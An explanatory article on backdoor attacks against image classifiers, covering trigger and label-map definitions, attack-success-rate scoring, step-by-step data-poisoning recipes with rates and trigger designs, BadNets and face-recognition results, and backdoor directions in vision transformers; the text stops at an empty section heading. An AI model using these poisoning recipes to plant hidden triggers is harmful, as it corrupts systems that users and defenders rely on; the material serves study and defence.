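# Backdoors in image classifiers that send triggered images to a chosen class, and how they differ from backdoors in prompted models

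## Image classifiers, triggers and target classes

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, an attacker tampers with the classifier before it goes into use. It still labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The trigger can be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. Some papers write "trojan" for "backdoor". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first backdoor made with poisoned training data to 2017, and most of the attacks since then have also been on computer vision.

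Image classifiers are convenient for studying backdoors because they choose each answer from a short, fixed list of classes. An experimenter can specify the wrong class the attacker wants and count how often the model outputs it. A model that composes its own answer to a user's prompt has no such list, and many of the defenses that work against backdoored classifiers depend on having one.

### From an image to a label

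A computer stores an image as a row of numbers, such as 3,072 numbers for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A neural network with K classes (K = 10 for a digit reader) passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer outputs K probabilities. The predicted label, written f(x) for an image x, is the class with the highest probability.

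*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), the paper behind the 2017 attack, describes the usual procedure for setting a network's weights. The trainer takes images whose correct labels are known, picks a loss function that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and adjusts the weights until the total loss over the training set is small. No step in this procedure checks why an image has its label. If many training images labelled "speed limit" also show a yellow square, the network can lower its loss by using the square to predict the label.

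The user holds back some labelled images during training and measures the network's accuracy on them to find out whether it works on new images. Gu and colleagues model a user who accepts any network that reaches a set accuracy on this held-out set. A backdoored network passes because accuracy depends only on how it classifies the held-out images, and the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary images do not contain. For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner, after confirming that this corner is dark in every untouched image. A larger test set would not have helped the user, since that corner would have been dark in the extra images too.

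Gu and colleagues compared their backdoored digit classifiers with one trained without a backdoor. The backdoored models' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, list barely affected clean accuracy as one of the two requirements of a typical backdoor, so that nobody can identify the tampered model by comparing scores. Ordinary test images could still expose a backdoor if they happen to contain its trigger. Some attacks on face recognition use sunglasses or earrings as triggers, and a test set of ordinary portraits might well include a few people wearing them.

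### The trigger function and the label map

The formal definition needs two functions. The trigger function T takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger added. The label map G takes the true class of an image and returns the class that the attacker wants for the triggered version. For an image x with true class y, a backdoored classifier should satisfy

f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = G(y).

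*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) and most other papers in the field use this form with different letters. Trained networks meet the two conditions for most images but not all, so every experiment reports a score for each condition.

Three label maps cover most of the literature. In the formulas, t is the target class, s is a source class, and the classes are numbered from 0 to K − 1.

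- **All-to-one:** G(y) = t for every y, so that any road sign with the sticker becomes a speed-limit sign, or any digit with the bright pixel becomes a 7.
- **One-to-one (source-specific):** G(s) = t and G(y) = y for all other classes, so that a stop sign with the sticker becomes a speed-limit sign while a warning sign with the same sticker stays a warning sign.
- **All-to-all:** G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, so that a triggered 0 becomes a 1, a triggered 1 becomes a 2, and a triggered 9 becomes a 0.

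*FIBA* (2021), a paper on attacks against medical image analysis, names all-to-one and one-to-one as the two widely used settings. Doan and colleagues point out that an all-to-all attack, despite its name, gives the attacker only one possible wrong label for any given image, because the label map G fixes it in advance. Later attacks loosen this restriction, for example by using one trigger that leads to several target classes (all-to-X). Gu and colleagues also tried a variant with no label map, in which a triggered traffic sign gets a randomly chosen wrong label and the attacker only wants to reduce accuracy.

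The number of possible maps limits what a defender can search. A classifier with K classes has K all-to-one maps, one for each target, and K(K − 1) one-to-one maps, one for each ordered pair of different classes. If G may be any rule, there are K to the power K maps. With ten digits, that makes 10 all-to-one maps, 90 one-to-one maps (Gu and colleagues ran all 90) and ten billion maps altogether, including the one that changes nothing. A defender who assumes an all-to-one attack can try every target in turn, but no defender can try all ten billion maps.

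### Adversarial examples and wrong labels

Adversarial examples are probably the best-known attack on image classifiers. They are images with small changes, sometimes too faint for a person to see, that make a classifier fail. The attacker changes the input and does not touch the training. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, give the standard method, which starts from an image x and a trained network f and searches for a change δ that minimizes the loss between f(x + δ) and the wanted label t, while keeping the size of δ below a fixed limit ε. The attacker runs this search for each image at the time of the attack.

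In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger first and then arranges for the network to learn it, so the attacker can choose the trigger freely. Gu and colleagues contrast their backdoor, which can be triggered by a plain yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, with an earlier attack by other researchers. That attack also used stickers to make a network misread a stop sign, but the network had been trained honestly, so the attackers had to compute a sticker pattern that happened to fool it.

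Universal adversarial perturbations are harder to distinguish from backdoor triggers, because a single fixed change fools an honestly trained network on many different images. The two can be told apart by checking how an honestly trained copy of the network labels the same image. An adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness that the honest network already has, while a backdoor trigger works because the network was tampered with. Gu and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, which requires the backdoored network's label on triggered inputs to differ from the honest network's. They also expect backdoors to persist even if adversarial examples are cured, since classifiers are meant to recognise properties of images and treat those images differently. That argument seems right about what networks can represent, but it doesn't address how hard a backdoor is to find.

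Plain mislabelling differs from a backdoor in that it needs no trigger. If an attacker labels a large number of stop signs as speed-limit signs, a network trained on them will misread stop signs even without a sticker, and its ordinary accuracy will fall. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a chosen class to be misclassified 99% of the time, and they note that a validation set would have exposed it. An attacker may instead plant a few wrong labels to change the prediction on a handful of particular images, which hardly affects average accuracy. The effect is limited to those images, whereas a trigger works on images that the attacker has never seen.

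An attacker who uses a trigger has to act twice, first corrupting the training data and later adding the trigger to an input, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

### Three ways in

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, traces the threat to the common practices of downloading unverified datasets, downloading unverified trained networks, and handing the training to an outside company. Each gives the attacker a different amount of control.

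In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker publishes or tampers with a dataset, and the victim trains on it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) states the usual assumptions that the attacker can change the training data in any way before releasing it but has no access to the network's architecture or the loss function. The victim controls everything else, and can inspect the data, throw some of it out or change how the training runs.

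**Outsourced training.** The victim sends a network design and a dataset to a cloud service and gets back the trained weights. In Gu and colleagues' version, the service is the attacker. It may add its own images and labels, alter settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. It must return a network with the design the victim ordered, and the network must reach the required accuracy on a validation set the service has not seen. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, also assumes that the attacker cannot change the structure, because the user would notice. That assumption has weakened. NIST lists attacks that hide the backdoor in the structure itself, which work on users who do not inspect it. A victim who suspects a backdoor can still modify the returned network, for instance by training it a little further on a small clean dataset.

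An attacker who supplies a model for download controls the data, the training and the network. Doan and colleagues assume this much access because their attack trains a trigger generator and the classifier together. The attacker cannot control what the victim does afterwards, such as filtering images before they reach the network. The victim can also retrain the model if they have the weights, but not if they only send images to someone else's server.

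Retraining can remove the attacker's target class. People often download a network to adapt it to a new task, which may have different classes. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that sorted American traffic signs into three classes, then retrained it, as a victim would, to sort Swedish signs into five. In this setting, they count the attack as a success if triggered images get different labels than an honestly trained network would give them, and no longer require a particular wrong label.

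Li and colleagues rank the three routes by how much power the attacker has, from poisoned data (the least) through outsourced training to a downloaded model (the most). The defender has fewer options at each step. An attack that needs only poisoned data therefore also works for an attacker with more control, while defenders can use a method that needs only the finished network in all three cases.

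It is hard to say how often backdoor attacks on image classifiers happen outside the laboratory. NIST calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, and none of the documented cases it gives involves a backdoored image classifier. The cases are a chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

### Scoring an attack

The two conditions in the definition give two scores. Clean accuracy measures the first condition, f(x) = y:

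clean accuracy = (number of clean test images with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of clean test images).

The attack success rate, or ASR, measures the second. It should count only images whose label the attacker wants to change, which are those with G(y) ≠ y:

ASR = (number of test images with G(y) ≠ y and f(T(x)) = G(y)) ÷ (number of test images with G(y) ≠ y).

In an all-to-one attack, the condition G(y) ≠ y removes exactly the images already in the target class, so the formula becomes the one Riaz and Yu use.

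CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has 10,000 test images, exactly 1,000 from each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). If the target class is "truck", the experimenter sets aside the 1,000 trucks, adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images and counts how many the network labels as trucks. If the count is 8,766, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,766 ÷ 9,000, or 97.4%.

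Now leave the trucks in. A perfect classifier with no backdoor, which ignores the trigger entirely, will label all 1,000 triggered trucks as trucks and none of the other 9,000. The score comes to 1,000 ÷ 10,000, so a model that nobody has attacked gets an "attack success rate" of 10%. The same mistake barely shows on the backdoored network, whose score moves from 97.4% to 97.7% if it gets the trucks right. In general, with K classes of equal size and every triggered target-class image still labelled as the target, the faulty score is

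1/K + (1 − 1/K) × ASR.

The error is therefore largest when the true ASR is near zero, which is the result experimenters look for when testing a defence. A completely repaired CIFAR-10 network would still appear to have an ASR of 10%, and a repaired two-class network would appear to have one of 50%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines ASR over the whole test set, including the target class. Anyone comparing low figures from different papers therefore has to check which images each paper included.

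The attack success rate (ASR) for an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 is measured on all 10,000 test images, because the attack gives every class a new label. For a one-to-one attack, it is measured only on the 1,000 images of the source class. An all-to-one backdoor could also get a perfect score on those images, so evaluating a one-to-one attack requires a separate check that triggered images from the other classes keep their correct labels.

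Even a correctly computed ASR is not quite zero for an honestly trained network, because the network still makes some errors. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is 95% accurate and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it will misclassify about 50 of the 9,000 non-trucks as trucks, for an ASR of 0.6%. The trigger can also cause errors by covering part of the image. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on traffic signs and tested their honestly trained network on them, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The fair comparison for a backdoored network is therefore an honestly trained network's score on the same triggered images.

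## How a network learns to tie a trigger to a class

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels. A clean-label attack leaves every label looking correct. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, ran a typical all-to-one version on CIFAR-10. With "truck" as the target class, the steps are:

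1. The attacker chooses images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that means 2,500 of the 50,000 training images.
2. The attacker adds the trigger, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, to each of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the square covers 9 of them, or 0.9%.
3. The attacker relabels all 2,500 images as trucks, whatever they show.
4. The victim trains a network on the result in the usual way.

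The network that Wang and colleagues trained this way had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%.

If the attacker takes the 2,500 images from the nine other classes, the truck class grows from 5,000 images to 7,500, and a third of the images labeled "truck" are really birds, ships or other non-trucks with a white square. Almost no other training image has a white square in that position. The rule "white square means truck" is therefore right almost every time it applies, and training reinforces any rule that predicts the labels.

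Backdoor training works whether or not the original images stay in the training set. Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added triggered copies, so their networks could see the same digit twice, once with its correct label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label. Only the trigger can then explain the change of label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, altered 10% of the images in each class without keeping the originals.

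### Two tasks in one loss

The victim minimizes the average loss over the whole training set. With a poisoning rate of p, that average splits into two parts:

L = (1 − p) × (average loss on clean images) + p × (average loss on poisoned images).

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) write the same split without the weights. They call the two parts the clean task and the backdoor task, and the victim sees only their total.

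The usual loss for a single image is cross-entropy, which equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Suppose a network has learned the ordinary task well and ignores the white square. It gives a typical clean image's label a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. A poisoned image of a frog with a white square is labeled "truck", but the network gives that label a probability of 0.001, for a loss of about 6.9. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the clean images add 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, to the average loss, and the poisoned images add 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35. The poisoned images therefore account for almost nine tenths of the loss, and training will change the weights to reduce it.

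It can do so without giving up any accuracy on clean images. The two tasks would conflict if the same image appeared with two different labels, but a frog and a frog with a white square are different inputs, and a network can respond differently to them. One way to see how little this takes is to look at the scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. Let s(x) be an honest network's score for the target class, and let d(x) be 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A backdoored network could replace s(x) with

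s(x) + c × d(x),

where c is a constant larger than any lead that another class can have. On clean images the extra term is zero and nothing changes. On triggered images the target class always wins. So an all-to-one backdoor needs only a trigger detector and a strong connection from that detector to one output.

Other label maps require more than adding an extra term to one class's score whenever the trigger appears. In a one-to-one attack, the network must add the term only when the image has the trigger and belongs to the source class. In an all-to-all attack, the term can't always go to the same class, because the network must identify the digit before it can output the next one.

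Gu and colleagues describe a similar design with three networks. One performs the normal task, a second produces the attacker's labels, and a third detects the trigger and chooses between the other two. An attacker can't use this design if they must return the architecture the user ordered. The paper's experiments tested whether an ordinary network trained on poisoned data could learn weights that produce the same behavior.

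If a network can learn the trigger and still classify clean images correctly, the user cannot detect the backdoor from the training error. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the theory of backdoor poisoning, points out that such a model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean test data. With ordinary mislabelling, a user might notice that some training images are hard to fit, but triggered images are easy to fit because the trigger predicts their labels.

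### BadNets on digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to look for local patterns, followed by two ordinary layers. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image.

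They ran all 90 one-to-one attacks with the single pixel. The least successful attack, which made the network label a 1 as a 5, failed to produce the attacker's label on only 0.09% of the triggered images, or roughly one in 1,100.

The all-to-all attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images, more than any of the one-to-one attacks but close to the network's ordinary error of 0.48%. The digit 9 was the hardest, with an error of 0.99% both with and without the trigger. This is what one would expect if the network has to recognise the digit first, since it can't turn a 9 into a 0 if it misreads the 9. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and a network that often misreads clean images would have more trouble with this mapping.

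The digit experiments are limited evidence about attackers who can only poison data. In some of the attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the number of images per training step before the training error would settle. Someone who only publishes a dataset can't make those changes, though a malicious training service can. They also poisoned a large share of the training set by later standards. They describe the attack as succeeding even when triggered images make up "only 10%" of the training set. Adding more triggered images lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones.

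The traffic-sign experiments were closer to a real application. The dataset had 8,612 images of American road scenes, and the network had to find the signs in each image and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size a Post-it note would be on a real sign. Gu and colleagues scaled the trigger to the size of the sign in the image but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle because they had no data on the angle.

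The one-to-one attack aimed to make the network classify a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. It succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 93.7% with the flower and 94.2% with the bomb. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 90.2% and 87.1% respectively, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues call these averages comparable, which is fair for the square and the flower but overstates the similarity for the bomb. Accuracy also fell more in the target class, speed-limit signs, than it did on average. The honest network recognised 88.3% of clean speed-limit signs, while the networks backdoored with the flower, the square and the bomb recognised 84.7%, 82.9% and 76.3%. A user who compared each class separately with an honest network would have had some reason to suspect the bomb network, but the scores would not have revealed that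 the trigger was a bomb sticker.

They then stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that a trigger added digitally during training can work as a physical object, but not how often it would.

In the untargeted variant, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 86.4% of clean signs. The network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of signs with the yellow square correctly, so the backdoor caused almost all of the failure.

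### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor survives when a victim retrains the American network on Swedish signs. The simulated victim gave the network a new last layer with five outputs, retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean signs, and left the convolutional layers unchanged. This was a common way to reuse image networks at the time, since the convolutional layers detect shapes useful for many tasks.

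The backdoor survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones, a fall of 13.3 percentage points. For a network retrained from an American one without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

People often quote a larger figure, an average drop of 25%, because it appears in the paper's abstract. Gu and colleagues got that figure only after they found the neurons in the American network that responded to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k. The victim then retrained the network as before.

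| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored network, unchanged (k = 1) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

With k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest network's score on the same images. This difference appears to be the source of the 25%. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but in their table it is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the unstrengthened backdoored network's. Strengthening the backdoor also requires direct access to the weights, so the stronger result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only poison a dataset.

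### About fifty images among 600,000

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues considered a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker does not know the network's architecture, has not seen the rest of the training data and can only slip a few images into the training set, as a dishonest employee might. The attacker wants a face-recognition system to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person of the attacker's choice.

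They trained a face-recognition network called DeepID from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network assigned the target person a probability above 0.85.

In the result that people usually cite, Chen and colleagues pasted medium-sized purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled all 57 as the target person. A network trained with these images identified about 90% of faces with the sunglasses as that person. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data.

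Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of 600,000. The effective rate was probably somewhat higher. Some people appeared in far more frames than others, so each training pass drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 in total. The numbers of poisoned images tested (57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154) correspond to 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that smaller total. By either measure, the attack needed a far smaller share of poisoned images than the 10% in the digit experiments.

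The same imbalance helped to hide the poison. The clean data already contained very different numbers of images per person, so adding 57 more did not make the target class stand out to a defender looking for labels with too many images. On CIFAR-10, where every class has exactly 5,000 training images, a defender could find the truck class at once with the same check.

The attacker can also make the trigger faint in training and strong in the attack. Chen and colleagues did this by blending a pattern k into an image x:

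blended image = α × k + (1 − α) × x.

A small α makes the pattern hard to see. Blending the purple sunglasses into 57 training faces at α = 0.2 was still enough for a success rate above 90% when the test faces had the sunglasses at full strength. A pattern of random noise, blended over the whole image at α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in the attack, needed 115 training images to reach 97.4%.

The figure of about 50 images applies only to good triggers, and a poor trigger can need ten times as many. Under the same faint-then-strong scheme, 57 images with large black-framed reading glasses gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and 115 images with the medium-sized pair gave 22.13%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the frames cover less of the face than the sunglasses do, which leaves the network less to learn from. With 577 images, every pattern they tried exceeded 90%.

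The narrowest attack needed the fewest images. It made the system misidentify only one particular photograph and slightly noisy versions of it, whereas the sunglasses work on anybody's face. Five poisoned copies of the photograph were enough, and the attack worked every time in ten repeated experiments.

Real glasses were harder to use as triggers. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends, each from five angles, in real sunglasses and reading glasses. For each friend, they trained on the photographs of the other four plus digitally edited faces. With 40 poisoned images in total, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two of the friends. For the other three, some photographs still failed after 200 poisoned images. These success rates are rough because each is based on five photographs.

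Chen and colleagues also used the poisoned data to train only the last layer of a second network, VGG-Face, whose earlier layers had been trained on clean faces. The five-image attack still worked every time. The sunglasses needed 230 images to pass 90% success, roughly four times as many as before, while the noise pattern needed only 11 and reached 99.86%. Because the earlier layers never changed, the poisoned data could not have produced a trigger detector in them. The last layer must have linked the target class to features that the clean network already had. A trigger that produces an unusual response in a clean network can be turned into a backdoor with very few poisoned images.

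### Trigger neurons

When the attacker's data or code trains the whole network, the network can also learn new features for the trigger. Gu and colleagues plotted the filters in the first convolutional layer of the all-to-all digit networks and found some that appeared to detect only the bright pixel or the pattern.

They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They attribute this to the many sizes and angles at which a sticker appears in road scenes, which no single small filter can match. The network may instead detect edges and patches of colour in its early layers and combine them into a sticker detector in later layers, as it does for ordinary shapes.

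Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active, on average, for triggered images but not for clean ones. The layer's other neurons behaved the same for both. Because the victim had kept the convolutional layers, the three groups still responded to triggered Swedish signs after the retraining, which explains how the backdoor survived.

A difference in average activations does not prove that these neurons cause the wrong label. The strengthening experiment is better evidence, because amplifying the neurons made the network fail on many more triggered signs. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs, from 74.9% to 59.4% at the highest setting. Clean accuracy should have stayed about the same if the neurons played no part in processing clean images, so they are probably less specialised than the averages suggest, or at least become so when their input is multiplied by 100.

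### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token collects information from the whole image, and the network predicts the class from this token after the last layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the tokens. A feature in these networks often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations, rather than a single neuron.

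Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction that stands for the trigger. They took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, ran both through the network and subtracted the clean activations from the triggered ones. Most of what is particular to each image cancels out in the subtraction. The average over all pairs is the backdoor direction r:

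r = average of (activations for T(x) − activations for x).

Each layer gives its own r. For the main results, they chose the layer where the direction's effect on the network's predictions rose most sharply. They tested publicly available models trained on three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet, with several kinds of trigger and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The averages below are for the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%.

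First they added r to the activations of clean images. If r represents the trigger, the network should then act as though the trigger were there. It did, putting 93.7% of the clean images in the target class on average. They then subtracted r from the activations of triggered images, which had a weaker effect. The network gave the correct label to 53.8% of them, compared with 2.1% without the subtraction. When they changed only the summary token, adding r put 67.6% of clean images in the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct label for 21.3% of triggered images.

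Their last intervention changes the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the tokens, they computed

new W = W − r rᵀ W,

with r scaled to length 1. This removes the part of each update that lies along r, so these layers can no longer write anything in that direction. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The network gave 64.7% of triggered images their original label. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least some of the remaining errors to the trigger itself, which distorts the image.

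This is the strongest of the three results because deleting one direction out of several hundred removes the backdoor but almost none of the clean accuracy, which is hard to explain unless the backdoor depends on that direction. By contrast, adding a large enough vector to a network's activations can change its predictions for many reasons, and Karayalçin and colleagues warn that subtracting r in the later layers might just stop the network from ever choosing the target class.

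After the removal, the ASR fell below 5% in every attack except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where a faint picture covers the whole image. In one of the models, the ASR for that attack was still 53.9%, so removing a single direction was evidently not enough. The method is not a practical defense, because computing r requires images with the trigger on them, and a defender who has those already knows what the trigger is.

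The layer at which the direction starts to matter depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a patch in a fixed place, adding r to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but the summary token did not carry the trigger until later layers. When the trigger slightly changed the whole image, the summary token carried it earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because each patch of such an image contains enough of the trigger to be detected on its own.

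Karayalçin and colleagues also used the direction to examine how backdoors relate to adversarial examples. They cite earlier experiments on convolutional networks, in which other researchers searched for small changes to an image that make a backdoored network misclassify it. The misclassified images landed in the target class unusually often, which would suggest that the search finds and uses the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the search on the vision transformers and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 out of 255.

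On CIFAR-100 the results varied widely with the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 41% of the adversarial examples reached the target class for an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image. For the blended trigger the figure was 0.2%, less than the 1% expected if the examples were spread evenly over the 100 classes. The activations also varied with the trigger. For two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, adversarial examples that reached the target class had moved the activations along r in the middle layers. For the visible BadNets patch, any similarity to r appeared only in the last layers, where it may only reflect that the network was about to predict the target class. A likely reason for the difference is that a search limited to faint changes can imitate a faint trigger but cannot produce a bright square.

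The link was more consistent when the search started from triggered images. About 20% to 50% of the adversarial examples went back to their original class, and the change in activations pointed away from r in the later layers for every kind of trigger. The search usually has to undo the backdoor before it can change a triggered image's label.

### Learning speed

The direction experiments were done on trained networks, but other researchers have tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images during training to see which the network reduces first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss on both kinds of image. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases. For six of the attacks, it was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the training set), when the loss on clean images still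 had much further to fall. The defence they propose relies on this difference.

A network can recognise the white square from nine pixels that are the same in every poisoned image, whereas recognising trucks takes features that work for both red and white trucks, seen from the front or the side. Training on each poisoned image therefore changes the weights in nearly the same direction, and the changes add up.

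In their BackdoorBench experiments, Wu and colleagues recorded the gradients, which are the changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on each image. Gradients from poisoned images were larger than those from clean images and much more similar to each other, especially in the early epochs. This held at every poisoning rate and trigger strength in that comparison.

Li and colleagues argue that a good backdoor must be learned quickly. If a trigger were hard to learn, the attacker would have to poison more images, which would make the attack easier to notice. The face-recognition results fit this argument, since the attack needed about ten times as many poisoned images with the black-framed glasses as with the sunglasses. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher poisoning rates and for attacks with a higher success rate.

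Wu and colleagues found that networks usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, but in some runs of BadNets, the simplest attack, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, even though the finished network had a high ASR. In Li and colleagues' experiments, BadNets was among the attacks that networks had nearly finished learning after two epochs. Different training settings might explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues switched off data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for instance by cropping or flipping them, because it interferes with backdoors. Cropping can easily remove a small patch near the edge, for example.

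Even when the average loss on poisoned images drops quickly, some poisoned images keep a high loss. Li and colleagues note that after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too, so someone who looks only at the end of training will not see the difference in loss between clean and poisoned images.

A network that learns the trigger first may still encode the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues estimated how much information about the input remains in a network's last hidden layer, again with a BadNets trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10. The estimate was higher for poisoned images than for clean ones and stayed higher until the end of training. They conclude that the network encodes both the trigger and the original content, such as a white square and a frog. Such estimates are delicate. The quantity is constant in an ordinary network, so they had to add random noise inside the network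 to make it meaningful. But their conclusion agrees with the vision-transformer results, in which removing the backdoor direction from the weights restored the correct label for most triggered images.

All of this evidence on speed comes from attacks with one target class, where the shortcut is quick to learn because the trigger alone determines the answer. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 (100 images), the all-to-one attack reached an ASR of 87.8%. An all-to-all attack with the same trigger and number of images reached 43.8%.

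## Kinds of trigger, and attacks that leave labels correct

A white square makes a good trigger because it looks the same in every poisoned image. An attacker can use many other features as triggers, as long as the poisoned images share them, and some are much harder for a person to notice.

One formula covers the two simplest kinds of trigger, patches and blends. Let k be the pattern the attacker adds, and let m be a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered image is

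T(x) = m × k + (1 − m) × x,

worked out pixel by pixel. For a patch, m is 1 inside a small area and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern replaces the original pixels in that area. A person can see the patch, and the network only has to detect a few fixed pixel values in a fixed place.

Setting m to the same small value α at every pixel gives the blend that Chen and colleagues used for their noise pattern. In the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues blend in a picture of Hello Kitty at α = 0.2. A grey pixel with a value of 100 becomes 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131 under a white part of the picture and 80 under a black part. A person sees a slightly faded photograph and perhaps a faint outline of the cartoon cat. Each pixel provides only weak evidence of the trigger, but the picture is always in the same position, so the network can combine evidence from the whole image.

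Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image instead of adding anything to it. If w(p) is a small shift that varies smoothly with the position p, the warped image takes its value at p from a nearby point of the original:

T(x)(p) = x(p + w(p)).

The distorted image still contains all its objects, with their edges slightly displaced. Nguyen and Tran report that people are bad at noticing such distortions, while networks are very good at it. The distortion w is the same for every image, so edges in a given place always shift the same way, and the network can use this consistency.

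Their first networks had high attack success rates (ASRs), but they were detecting tiny pixel-level traces left by the warping software instead of the warp itself. The remedy, described in *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), is to give 10% of the training images the warp and the target label, and to give another 20% a warp with random noise while keeping their correct labels. Traces of warping in general then no longer predict the target class, and the network has to learn the attacker's particular warp. This requires control over the training, so an attacker who only publishes a dataset can't do it.

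Patches, blends and warps apply one fixed change to every image, while input-specific triggers change each image differently. In an attack called SSBA, an encoder network hides a short string of text in each image, making pixel changes that depend on the image and that a person doesn't notice. The classifier can still learn the trigger because the same encoder hides the same string every time, which leaves a common trace. An earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran trains a trigger generator together with the classifier, so that the classifier learns to respond to the generator's triggers. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such a trigger cannot be reused on another image.

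Semantic triggers are natural objects or properties, such as glasses or a reflection in a window. The photograph may be completely unedited, so it looks normal to a person and contains no added pattern for a defender to find. The network can use whatever visual features distinguish faces with glasses from faces without them. But the attacker has less control over when the backdoor activates, because people who know nothing about it also wear glasses and will set it off by accident.

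### Size, position and colour

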